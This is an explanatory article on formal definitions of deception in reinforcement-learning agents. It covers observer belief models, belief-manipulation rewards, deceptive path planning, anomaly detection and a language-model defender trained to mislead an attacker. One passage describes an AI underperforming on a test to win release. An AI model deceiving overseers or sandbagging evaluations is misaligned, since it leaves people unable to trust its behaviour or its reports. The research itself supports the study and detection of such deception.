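# Formal definitions of deception in reinforcement-learning agents

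## Background: learning agents, observers and the meaning of deception

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a computer program or robot) learns how to act from rewards. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and chess, control power grids and route vehicles, as Chelărescu recounts in *Deception in Social Learning* (2021).

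Deception becomes an issue when an agent's reward depends on what someone else believes. A robot carrying valuable freight does better if thieves misjudge its destination, and a program that people grade does better if the graders miss its mistakes. Some researchers want to build agents that can deceive, for security or privacy, and others want to detect or prevent such agents. Both groups need a definition they can apply to a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. Ordinary language is not much help, because philosophers still disagree about what deception is between two people, and it is unclear whether a deceptive machine believes or intends anything.

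### Agents that learn from reward

The usual mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and r gives the reward for each step. γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

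Suppose a delivery robot is at a fork in front of two loading bays, A and B, with a parcel for bay A. It can try door A, try door B, or enter a side lane that runs behind both bays and leads to either. Door A opens with probability 0.8 on each try, and if it sticks, the robot stays at the fork and can try again. The lane never fails but takes an extra step. The robot receives 10 points for reaching bay A and nothing for anything else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

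The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of its rewards with each one discounted by how late it comes:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Under the policy "enter the lane, then enter bay A", the reward comes at the second step, so the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the policy "keep trying door A", the expected return V satisfies V = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because one time in five the robot is back where it started, one step later. That gives V ≈ 9.76, so the door is the better choice. The expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy afterwards is called the Q-value. Here the Q-value is 9 for the lane and 9.76 for door A. A learning agent starts without these numbers and estimates them from experience.

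If door A opened on fewer than about 47 per cent of tries, the lane would be the better choice. So a bystander who sees the robot enter the lane cannot tell from that alone whether the door opens too rarely or somebody designed the robot to hide its destination.

### What an observer believes

The robot in this example always knows which state it is in. Often an agent does not, and the model for that case is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds a set of observations and the probability of receiving each one in each state. The agent then has to carry a belief b, a probability for every possible state, and revise it as it goes. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

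b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over s is the probability of s′ before the new observation, and the factor O weights it by how likely the agent was to observe what it did if the state is s′. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Anyone who watches the robot is in a similar position, except that the hidden thing is now the robot's goal. Liu and colleagues represent this by giving the observer a set of candidate reward functions and a probability for each, given the actions so far. Suppose a guard watches the fork and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each bay. The guard expects a robot bound for A to turn towards door A with probability 0.7, to enter the lane with probability 0.2, and to turn towards door B, by some error, with probability 0.1. For a robot bound for B the guard expects the mirror image. The robot turns towards door A. Bayes'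 rule gives

P(A | turn to A) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.875

If the robot had entered the lane, the guard's probability would have stayed at 0.5, because that move is equally likely under both hypotheses. So if the parcel is for bay B, turning towards door A gives the guard a fairly strong false belief, while entering the lane leaves the guard undecided.

These figures depend on what the guard assumes about the robot. A guard who suspects a feint, and thinks that a robot bound for B would turn towards door A half the time, puts the probability that the robot is bound for A at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.58.

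People also do not reliably reason by Bayes' rule. Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, point out that programs that infer an agent's goal from its behaviour can be used to find the actual goal or to predict what a human onlooker, who may be wrong, will take the goal to be. They draw on stage magic, where the audience expects a trick and could in principle see everything, but is still fooled because people overlook some events and forget others.

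### What philosophers have meant by deception

In 2010 the philosopher Thomas Carson defined deception as intentionally causing another person to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* presents his definition alongside competing ones. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli start from the same philosophical literature in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* and express deception in terms of cause and effect between agents' decisions.

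Carson's definition requires "causing" a false belief, so if the guard is not taken in, there was only an attempt to deceive. It also requires intention, which excludes accidents. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means David Lewis and Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis, but nobody intended to mislead anyone. The definition also excludes honest mistakes, such as when Steffi wrongly believes that there is no talk on Friday and tells Paul, who then believes it too. Carson uses "mislead" for the wider class that includes unintended cases. Several philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, hold instead that one can deceive without meaning to.

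Carson requires only that the deceiver not believe the proposition is true, whereas an older definition required the deceiver to believe or know that it was false. Carson's condition therefore covers Michael, who has no view about the state of a bridge but persuades Gertrude that it is safe when it is not. The difference matters for programs that produce confident statements without checking whether they are true, if one is willing to attribute beliefs to programs.

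Deception differs from lying in that it does not require a statement. In Kant's example, someone packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Deception does not require falsehood either. Pavel tells the distrustful Trofim, truthfully, that he is going to Pinsk, expecting Trofim to conclude that he is going to Minsk, and Trofim does. Many philosophers also accept that some lies deceive no one, because everybody present knows the truth. This distinction is useful for reinforcement learning, since most agents of interest move about or make bids and never assert anything.

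The deceiver must also work through evidence, a condition that Carson's wording lacks. If Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on Ben's brain, it seems wrong to call this deception, whereas writing a book of fake proofs for Ben to read would qualify. By the same reasoning, an agent that directly altered an observer's memory would not be deceiving the observer, though it might be doing something worse.

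The longest-running dispute is about omission. Chisholm and Feehan argued in 1977 that deception need not produce a false belief. In what they called negative deception, the victim loses a true belief or never gets one. They also held that one can deceive by letting these results happen as well as by causing them. Together the two distinctions give eight cases. Most of the examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

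| Effect on the other person | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Acquires a false belief | Packing a bag so that a thief thinks the house will be empty | Saying nothing while someone reads a news story one knows to be false |
| Keeps a false belief | Planting evidence that props up a belief the person was about to drop | Not correcting a child's belief in Santa Claus |
| Loses a true belief | Distracting a forgetful person so that a memory goes | Not stopping the distraction |
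| Stays without a true belief | Hiding the newspaper page that reports an earthquake | Not mentioning the earthquake |

The obvious objection is that the lower half of the table describes ignorance, not error. Not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking it is Riga. Chisholm and Feehan conceded that Augustine and Aquinas did not use the word "deception" for hiding the truth. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, likewise treats withholding information and preventing people from acquiring true beliefs as separate concepts from deception. *The morality of deception* places a "large and principled break" between misleading someone and merely not revealing what one knows.

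Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, argues that half-truths and lies of omission can mislead as badly as outright lies, and that in some settings not speaking is itself a communication. Hiding a newspaper that reports an earthquake is still different from not mentioning the earthquake, although both leave the other person equally uninformed. *Beyond the Spell* (2024), a logical analysis of conjuring, distinguishes active concealment from mere withholding. Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, gave logical definitions of both deception by commission and deception by omission.

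Ignorance and error are harder to distinguish when beliefs are probabilities. A guard who assigns probability 0.5 to the wrong bay is ignorant and one who assigns it 0.875 is mistaken, but it is unclear how to classify one who assigns it 0.6. Carson's definition treats belief as all or nothing, so anyone who applies it to a Bayesian observer must either choose a threshold or replace "believes something false" with some measure of distance from the truth.

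### Hiding the true and showing the false

Computer scientists have mostly taken their vocabulary for deception from other fields. The military strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley defined deception as "the distortion of perceived reality" and held that it can be achieved only by dissimulation, which hides what is true, or simulation, which shows what is false. Each has three varieties. According to *Demystifying Deception Technology* (2018), information-security researchers use this taxonomy more than any other. *Lies We Can See* (2026) applies Whaley's version to AI agents in a game where a secret imposter kills other players. The descriptions in the table draw on the survey *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (2020), and the examples are behaviours of the imposter.

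| Tactic | What the deceiver does | Example from the game |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (dissimulation) | Removes the real thing from view | Checking for witnesses before a kill |
| Repackaging (dissimulation) | Makes the real thing look like something harmless | Passing off preparations for a kill as routine work |
| Dazzling (dissimulation) | Blurs the real thing by causing confusion | Calling an emergency meeting at a disruptive moment |
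| Mimicking (simulation) | Copies something real that the observer trusts | Trailing a victim at a distance that looks like chance company |
| Inventing (simulation) | Makes up something that does not exist | Fabricating an alibi |
| Decoying (simulation) | Draws attention to a false target | Framing another player as the imposter |

Computer security has standard examples of both kinds. *Deep Down the Rabbit Hole* (2021) classes honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract intruders, as simulation, and moving-target defence, which keeps changing a system's configuration, as dissimulation. The two kinds are less separate than the table suggests. Masters and colleagues report Whaley's view that every strategic deception contains some of each, because hiding one thing always shows another, if only by implication. For example, someone who hides coins in a jar also presents a house with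 no money in it. If Whaley is right, a theory that deals only with hiding leaves out part of what the observer comes to believe.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why computer science widened the definition of deception. The first is that it had to cover machines that do not have beliefs as such. Carson's definition depends on what the deceiver believes and intends, but a trained policy is often just a table of Q-values and may have no beliefs or intentions. Bell and Whaley ask how the scene differs from the way it appears, which has an answer whatever goes on inside the deceiver. The second reason is moral. In everyday use the word "deception" is an accusation, while researchers, especially in social robotics, had come to think that deception is a normal part of intelligent behaviour and sometimes benefits the person deceived. Castelfranchi, in *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive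 Us and Each Other*, gives the example of an information system that must misinform an unauthorised user to protect confidential data.

The target of deception can also be a machine. Attackers use programs called fuzzers, which send a website many odd inputs and rely on the status codes and version numbers it returns. *Deep Down the Rabbit Hole* notes that a defender can easily falsify these. The fuzzer has no beliefs in the philosopher's sense, but it still seems natural to say that the defender has fooled it.

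The wider definition has the drawback of covering a great deal. Under it, even a curtain counts as deception because, like camouflage, it distorts perceived reality. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), which used a similarly broad definition, found it hard to name any set of features that all deceptions share and settled for a family resemblance. Whaley's own earlier definition, a misperception that others induce intentionally, was narrower. Dropping intention is convenient for machines mainly because it avoids the hard question of whether they have intentions.

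In their 2021 survey, *Characterising Deception in AI*, Peta Masters, Wally Smith, Liz Sonenberg and Michael Kirley sorted deceptive systems into five categories: imitating, obfuscating, tricking, calculating and reframing.

Google's Duplex, a telephone assistant with humanlike pauses and hesitations, imitated a person when it booked an appointment at a hair salon whose employee thought the caller was human. Liu and colleagues illustrate obfuscating with an imagined driver in Paris who has three possible destinations and takes a route that makes middling progress towards all of them. In MindTrails, a board game that Masters and colleagues use as a test case, a player wins by tricking the opponent. The player tries to link two points on a grid with a trail of red tokens, while the opponent tries to guess which two and block the way, so the player lays red tokens near the wrong points to encourage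 a wrong guess. A calculating deceiver works out whether sending a false signal would be to its advantage, as in the signalling games of economics, where one player has private information and the other acts on whatever the first chooses to reveal. A magician reframes an event that a spectator saw by "reminding" the spectator that the cards were shuffled before the choice, when the shuffle came afterwards.

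These labels describe techniques and help readers navigate the literature, but they don't provide a test for deception. An onlooker could not use the label "obfuscating" to tell whether the Paris driver is deceiving someone or just avoiding roadworks.

### What a formal definition has to settle

A test for deception must specify whose belief counts. The robot's guard might be an ideal reasoner with the right probabilities or a tired person who looked away at the wrong moment, and the same manoeuvre can fool one and not the other. The relevant observer may also be someone the agent is not addressing, since people can deceive eavesdroppers. If the observer is a program, the test must also define what in the program counts as a belief.

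A definition must also specify the baseline against which it compares that belief. Suppose that the parcel is for bay A and the robot takes the lane. The guard's belief in the truth is unchanged from the prior of 0.5, but it is 0.375 lower than it would have been if the robot had simply gone to door A. Chisholm and Feehan used the second kind of baseline when they said that someone who keeps a false belief is deceived if, "but for the act", the person would have given it up. The choice of baseline settles much of the dispute over omission without any explicit argument about what "deception" means, so the baseline in any formal definition needs close examination.

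The remaining question is whether deception requires intention, which is hard to answer for reinforcement-learning agents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adapts a scale from the study of animals. Passive deception, such as camouflage, is at the bottom. Conditioned deception is a misleading habit, innate or learned, and tactical deception is the sophisticated social kind seen in primates and crows. An AI system would deceive tactically if it reasoned its way to misleading someone, for instance by underperforming on a test because that makes its release more likely. An agent that takes the lane because lanes happened to earn more reward in training seems to fit conditioned deception. Its training selected the behaviour, possibly for its effect on the guard, although the agent may contain no representation of a guard.

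Some recent work therefore does not require intention. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system as deceptive if it induces false beliefs that secure some benefit for it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) includes behavioural as well as strategic deception, but reserves certain forms, such as the false promise, for systems that pursue goals. Dropping intention makes a definition much easier to apply, but it also means counting the robot with the bad door as deceptive, even though that robot takes the lane because of the door and keeps the guard uninformed by accident.

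## How a model of the observer enters the agent's decisions

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward depends only on the state and the action, so an observer's beliefs don't affect the agent's choices. *Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) adds the observer's belief to the state, which lets the reward depend on it. An agent that maximises this reward will mislead the observer whenever doing so increases its reward, even without an explicit instruction to deceive.

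### Adding the belief to the state

The construction starts from an MDP with a nominal reward R(s, a), which is what the agent would earn if nobody were watching. Ornik and Topcu add a set of beliefs that the observer may hold. They replace R with a belief-induced reward L(s, B, a), the reward for taking action a in state s while the observer believes B. They also need a rule f for how the belief changes:

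P(Bₜ₊₁ = B′) = f(sₜ, Bₜ, aₜ, B′)

The pair (s, B) is now the state of a larger MDP. Every action moves the agent and may also change the observer's belief, and the agent looks for the policy that maximises the expected sum of L(sₜ, Bₜ, aₜ). Standard methods for solving MDPs work without change, but they must handle a separate state for each combination of original state and belief.

Suppose the guard in the delivery robot example wants to seize the parcel, which is bound for bay A. The guard waits at each bay with the probability it currently assigns to that bay being the destination. If b is the guard's probability for bay A, a delivery there is worth 10 × (1 − b) on average. The robot can feint by rolling up to door B and turning back, which takes one step. The guard judges the robot's moves by the same probabilities as before.

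| Plan | Guard's probability for A at delivery | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Try door A | 0.875 on the first try | 2.16, replanning if the door sticks |
| Lane | 0.5 | 4.50 |
| One feint, then lane | 0.125 | 7.09 |
| Two feints, then lane | 0.02 | 7.14 |
| Three feints, then lane | 0.003 | 6.54 |

Door A was the best choice when nobody was watching, but it is now the worst. The best policy is to feint twice and then take the lane. A third feint would lower b further, but the harm from the delay would outweigh that benefit.

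Ornik and Topcu's example has robbers, police and three banks on a grid. The agent earns 10 for every step it spends at its true target while the observer suspects a different one, and loses 10 for every step there while the observer suspects the right one. At each step the observer keeps its current belief with probability 0.9. Otherwise it switches to one of the targets that the agent's last move brought closer, if any. An agent that walks straight to its target and stays there averages −10 per step in the long run, because the observer eventually identifies the target and then has no reason to change its belief. The optimal policy averages about 3.9 by keeping the agent at its target until the observer identifies it, sending the agent towards another bank until the observer's belief changes, and then bringing it back. When Ornik and Topcu barred the agent from one of the false targets,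 it earned about as much as before, because it could feint towards the other. Barring it from both cut its earnings sharply.

They define deception as any use of information about L and the observer's belief dynamics to choose a better policy. This very broad definition does not require the observer's belief to be false, so it would also cover an agent that gains more by being understood. The robbers count as deceivers because L happens to reward them for the observer's mistakes. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a closely related model, introduced by Miura and Zilberstein in 2021, in which the agent's objective also depends on what it assumes the observer believes about it. According to the 2025 paper, Miura and Zilberstein used the model to formalise legibility and predictability, which make an agent easy to read.

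### What the agent has to know

The optimal policy depends on what the observer currently believes, how that belief changes, and how it affects the agent's reward. An opponent would prefer to hide all three, and Ornik and Topcu show how to plan when each one is unknown.

If the agent cannot see the observer's belief, the problem becomes a kind of POMDP with that belief as the hidden part of the state. If the agent does not know the update rule, it can plan for the worst rule in some plausible family. If it does not know the payoffs, it can plan with the lowest plausible value of L. In the robbers' game, these last two policies averaged about 3.5, not far below the fully informed agent's 3.9. The agent that could not see the observer's belief averaged less, but still did far better than one that went straight to the bank.

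The update rule is the hardest of the three to obtain, and the designer usually assumes one. In a typical example, from *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), the observer expects an agent to take a near-optimal path to its goal and infers the goal from how well the path so far fits each candidate. *AI Deception* describes deceptive reinforcement learning as the dual of inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of recovering an agent's reward from its behaviour. The deceiver assumes that an observer is making such an inference and chooses behaviour that will make it go wrong.

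The agent plans its deception using a model of the observer, and that model may be wrong. Suppose the guard at the fork is the suspicious one, who expects a feint half the time. Two feints then lower the guard's probability for A only to 0.34. The plan returns 4.83 instead of the predicted 7.14, little more than the 4.50 the robot would get by entering the lane at once. Ornik and Topcu ran a similar check in which their agent assumed the observer had a 0.1 chance of changing its mind, when the true chance was different. Small errors made little difference, but errors of more than 0.1 could lower the agent's reward considerably.

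Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that the same trick keeps deceiving their observer for as long as the agent repeats it, because the observer has no memory beyond its current belief.

### Paying an agent to mislead: Rescue the General

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) uses a method called Bayesian belief manipulation, which rewards the agent for every shift in the observer's belief away from the truth.

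The test was a computer game called Rescue the General, in which six soldiers share a map and each sees only the few tiles around them. Four blue soldiers know which direction the general is in and must drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find and shoot the general. One green soldier scores points by cutting down trees, whatever happens to the general. Only the red soldier can see which team the others belong to, so the blue soldiers have to cooperate without knowing who their teammates are.

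When red takes an action a, a blue soldier who reasons by Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that red is red by the factor

ρ = π\*(a | h) / Σ_z π_z(a | h) P(z)

Here π\* is the policy for red's true role, π_z is the policy for each possible role z, P(z) is the probability blue assigns to role z, and h is the history that led to the action. An action with ρ above 1 reveals information about red's role, and an action with ρ below 1 misleads blue. The agent receives a bonus of −α log ρ on top of its ordinary reward, where α is a weight.

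With the guard's expectations from the fork, a robot bound for A would get a bonus of −0.56 for turning to door A, 0 for entering the lane and 1.39 for a feint at door B. The bonus is measured against the observer's belief just before the action, so an agent that leaves that belief unchanged earns nothing. Because ρ is the ratio of the new belief to the old one, the bonuses from a whole game add up, apart from discounting, to the logarithm of the ratio between the observer's first and last probabilities for the truth. An agent that fools the observer early and reveals the truth later therefore loses the bonus it gained.

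The difficulty lies in h, because blue has to guess what red has seen, and red has to guess at blue's guess. Suppose red shoots east at the general. If blue thinks that red could see the general, the shot is incriminating, but if blue thinks that red had no idea the general was there, blue may take it for a stray shot. Red therefore needs second-order theory of mind, a model of what someone else thinks about oneself. Aitchison and colleagues trained a separate neural network to provide this model. They checked its guesses against the other players' actual predictions during training and discarded the network afterward.

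Aitchison and colleagues trained two groups of four agents, each from a different random seed, for 300 million interactions apiece. In one group red received the bonus with α = 0.5, which in early trials had come to about a quarter of its reward. In the other group nobody received it. Blue assigned an average probability of 0.707 to the other players' true roles when red had trained without the bonus, and 0.617 when red had trained with it. A blue soldier who only counted how many soldiers each team has would score 0.659, so they conclude that blue did worse against the bonus-trained red players than if it had seen nothing. The data hardly support so strong a claim, since the 95 per cent interval around 0.617 is ±0.08, which includes 0.659.

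The effect on winning was small. Red's average score rose only at the end of training, from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where a loss subtracts 10 points. Blue took longer to find a winning strategy but still found one.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, even in a game designed to make deception useful. In Ornik and Topcu's problem, the reward alone was enough to produce deception, but there a planner computed the best policy using the observer's update rule. A learning agent has to deceive by chance before it can learn that deception increases its reward. The green player did become steadily more deceptive, although it never received a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pass for green, so green had to avoid looking green to survive.

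A fixed bonus for misleading the observer rewards the wrong behaviour when an agent would do better to reveal itself, for instance to an ally. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) drops the bonus and goes back to using the task reward alone. Its agent simulates the observer's Bayesian updates k steps ahead. A learned value function estimates how much reward the resulting beliefs will bring, and the agent adjusts its policy to lead the observer towards beliefs with higher estimates. It conceals or advertises its role depending on which earns more reward.

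Sane and colleagues also tested Bayesian belief manipulation again. In Rescue the General, it won 4.7 per cent of games as red, against 10.1 per cent for the same learning algorithm without the bonus. It also did worse in the hidden-role game Avalon. They take this as proof that hard-coded deception is brittle, but in each game the gap is either smaller than its standard error or only slightly larger, so the safer conclusion is that the bonus did not help. Their own method won 20.5 per cent of games in Rescue the General when it looked three steps ahead, again with a very wide margin of error, and 6.6 per cent when it looked five steps ahead.

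They explain the drop with a bound on how far the agent's picture of the observer's belief can drift from the real one:

‖b̂ − b‖₁ ≤ 2kε

The left side adds up the errors over all roles and cannot exceed 2. On the right, ε is the largest error the agent makes at any step when estimating the log-probability that the observer assigns to the agent's action. With ε = 0.1 and five steps, the bound already allows half the maximum error. It is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that accumulated error caused the collapse. The result from Avalon is firmer. The agent won 36.3 per cent of games when it used its own view as a stand-in for everyone else's, and 55.7 per cent when it learned to estimate what each observer thought it could see.

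### Agents that model each other's models

All the observers so far take the agent's behaviour at face value, or at most allow for some error. An observer could also ask what the agent is trying to make people think. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) ranks agents by how far they take such reasoning, called their depth of mentalising. It builds on the interactive POMDP, a model whose hidden state includes the other agent's preferences and beliefs.

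| Depth | What the agent assumes about the other | Example |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Nothing; the other is part of the scenery | A sender who makes offers at random or by simple haggling |
| 0 | The other has depth −1 | A receiver who works out which kind of sender this is |
| 1 | The other has depth 0 | A sender who plans around the receiver's conclusions |
| 2 | The other has depth 1 | A player who sees through the bluff |

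An agent of depth k + 1 can simulate everything an agent of depth k will conclude and do. The agent of depth k cannot simulate the deeper agent, because its hypotheses don't include the true explanation of the deeper agent's behaviour. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero, so more evidence only moves its belief from one wrong explanation to another.

Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive when it knowingly installs a false belief, serves the deceiver at least as well as any other policy, and leads the victim to act in the deceiver's favour. For the false belief, they require a stretch of the game during which

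P(θ\* | h) ≥ P(θ† | h)

where θ† is the deceiver's true type, θ\* is some other type, and P is the victim's probability given the history h. This sets a low bar. The guard who sees the robot enter the lane and stays at 0.5 for each bay would satisfy it, although that guard is only ignorant. The other conditions have to carry more of the weight.

A false belief harms the victim by distorting its Q-values. The victim calculates each action's value by averaging over the types it thinks it may be facing, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If those probabilities are wrong, an action that serves the deceiver can look like the best one. Alon and colleagues measure the damage as the difference between the reward the victim received and the reward it expected. Ideally the comparison would be with what a player who saw through the deception would have earned, but the victim cannot know that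 figure.

They demonstrate this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. A depth −1 sender either makes random offers or haggles, starting low and raising its offer after each refusal until it reaches its limit. A depth 0 receiver can usually tell which type of sender it faces from the first few offers. It refuses low offers from a haggler to get higher ones, and accepts anything from a random sender because refusing would not affect later offers.

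A depth 1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a generous offer, which a haggler would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. Then the sender cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one, so the low offers do not change the receiver's belief, and the receiver keeps accepting. On average the sender keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's preferences.

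### Noticing behaviour that fits no model

The receiver cannot work out what the sender is doing, but it can detect that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues added a test for this and named the result ℵ-IPOMDP, after the Hebrew letter aleph. The receiver simulates many games with each type of sender it can imagine, then makes two checks on the real game.

The victim checks whether the opponent's actions look typical of its supposed type. If the sender is truly random, each offer should appear about as often as chance predicts. Where behaviour depends on what happened earlier, the victim compresses the real sequence of actions with gzip, a common file-compression program, and checks whether it shrinks about as much as the simulated sequences do. A supposedly random sender who keeps making the same low offer produces a sequence that shrinks more than expected. The victim also checks whether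 its own total reward falls within the range that the simulations predict.

If a type fails either test, the victim excludes it for the rest of the game. Once no types remain, the victim concludes that its opponent is outside its model of the world and stops relying on its beliefs. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every further offer. This hurts both players, but the sender can foresee it, so the threat of refusal protects the receiver. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the victim switches to the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

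Against a receiver with this test, the depth 1 sender still pretended to be random but had to do so more convincingly, with more varied offers and a fairer total. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. The deception continued because a sender that can simulate the receiver can also simulate the test and stay just below its threshold.

The test also raises false alarms. With strict thresholds, the receiver broke off games with senders who were in fact random, and lost money as a result. Even against deceivers, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no test, and no setting was best against every kind of sender. Alon and colleagues compare an overactive alarm to paranoia. An unusual but honest sender can set it off, because the test detects only that the receiver's model is wrong.

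A second game in the same paper shows that a deceiver's model can also be wrong. The game is zero-sum. One of two payoff tables is in force, and only the row player may know which. In the first table, the row player gets 4 if the column player chooses the left column and 0 if the column player chooses the middle. In the right column, the row player gets 2 for choosing the top row and −2 for the bottom. The second table swaps the left and middle columns and reverses the signs in the right one.

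If the first table is in force, a depth 1 row player bluffs by playing the bottom row, as if it knew the second was in force. A depth 0 column player believes the bluff, chooses left to hold the row player to 0, and loses 4. A depth 2 column player recognises the bluff and chooses right, so the row player loses 2 in every round. The row player believes its opponent has depth 0, so it attributes the unexpected choices to noise and keeps bluffing. With the ℵ test, it detects that a depth 0 opponent would not play this way and returns to honest play, after which both players earn 0.

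### Observers that learn

Repeated journeys create another problem for a deceptive agent, because an observer who later finds out where the agent was going can learn from it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested agents on a grid with five possible goals against a neural network that guessed the goal after seeing about half of each path. After every journey, the network trained on the full path and the true goal.

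Agents with a fixed way of hiding their goal did well at first, because the network had been trained only on journeys that didn't hide the goal. After training on 400 of the agents' journeys, it could predict the goal early in the trip. Adjusting the policy after each journey helped less than one might expect, because each adjustment was based on an observer that had changed by the next journey. Cao and colleagues got better results by training the agent's starting policy to keep working after the observer's coming updates, though the paths were somewhat longer. Even so, when they added pirates who chased the agent towards the goal the network rated most likely, capture rates rose for every method as the network trained on more journeys, but they rose more slowly for the new method.

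An agent built on a language model doesn't need an explicit update rule. In *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026), one language model defended private information, such as an employee's team, against another that tried to extract it. The defender won if the attacker accepted a wrong answer. In the hard cases, the attacker already had part of the truth, such as the employee's division, so a careless lie would contradict that information and expose the defender. The defender therefore had to find out what information the attacker had before choosing a lie.

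Xiao and colleagues trained the defender, a 14-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning with different rewards. "Accuracy" below is how often the defender correctly judged what the attacker knew at the start.

| Reward in training | Attacker fooled, hard cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (instructions only) | 13.2% | 36.0% |
| Fooling the attacker | 34.4% | 49.0% |
| Judging the attacker's knowledge | 40.6% | 53.3% |
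| Both | 42.4% | 58.7% |

Rewarding the defender for fooling the attacker also made it better at inferring what the attacker knew, and vice versa. A defender that learned to infer the attacker's knowledge became three times as good at fooling it, even with no reward for doing so. The defender had been instructed to mislead throughout, so training improved its ability to deceive but didn't give it the goal.

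The link between judging an attacker's knowledge correctly and fooling it is weaker for attackers that the defender did not meet in training. One of these attackers pretended to know things it did not. The defender trained only to fool attackers judged this one's knowledge correctly 34.7 per cent of the time, but fooled it in 45.8 per cent of hard cases, more often than it had fooled the attacker it trained against.

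## Withholding information about a goal

Much of the research on deceptive agents is about how they hide their reward functions. An observer who works out an agent's reward function can often predict where the agent will go and get there first. Liu and colleagues define deceptive reinforcement learning as earning as much reward as possible while making it hard for an observer to tell which reward function the agent is following. They treat this as the same problem as preserving privacy.

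Definitions of withholding information about a goal start from a decision problem in which the agent's reward depends on the observer's belief, meaning the probability the observer assigns to each candidate reward function. If the agent travels, each candidate is usually a possible destination. The observer knows all the candidates but not which one is real. By contrast, ordinary privacy methods for reinforcement learning start from a single reward function that the observer cannot see, and typically protect it by adding random noise to the learning rule.

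### How much an action reveals

The usual measure of the observer's uncertainty is Shannon entropy, in bits:

H = −Σᵢ P(rᵢ) log₂ P(rᵢ)

Here P(rᵢ) is the observer's probability for reward function rᵢ. Suppose two goals, A and B, are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. The agent then takes an action that the observer expects with probability 0.8 if the goal is A and 0.2 if it is B. By Bayes' rule, the observer's probability for A rises to 0.8, and the entropy falls to about 0.72 bits. An action that is equally likely under both goals gives the observer no information about the goal, so the entropy stays at 1 bit.

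Entropy measures how sure the observer is, not whether the observer is right. If the agent in this example is actually heading for B, the entropy still falls to 0.72 bits, but the observer is now mistaken. An agent that only tries to keep entropy high would therefore rate a successful feint no better than an honest move.

To get the likelihoods, the observer needs some expectation of how the agent behaves. Liu and colleagues assume that the observer expects near-optimal behaviour and adds up how much the agent has wasted under each candidate:

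Δᵢ(o) = Σ [Qᵢ(s, a) − max Qᵢ(s, a′)]

The sum runs over the observed states and actions, which together make up o, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ the agent could have taken. If every action was the best one for rᵢ, then Δᵢ is 0, and otherwise it is negative. The observer's probabilities follow from

P(rᵢ | o) ∝ P(rᵢ) × exp(Δᵢ(o))

Suppose the delivery robot is in a warehouse whose aisles form a grid. Bay A is six steps north and four steps west of the robot, and bay B is six steps north and four steps east. The robot loses one point per step, and there is no discounting. It is going to A and is about to make its first move.

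| First move | Points wasted if bound for A | Points wasted if bound for B | Observer's probability for A | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| North | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| South | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| East | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

A step north hides the goal without losing any points, because it is on a shortest route to both bays. A step south hides the goal equally well but loses two points.

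These probabilities depend on the scale of the rewards and costs. If every reward and cost were ten times larger, the best routes would be the same, but a single step west would make the observer practically certain of A. The choice of scale therefore implicitly sets how much waste the observer expects from a sensible agent.

### Deceptive steps and deceptive paths

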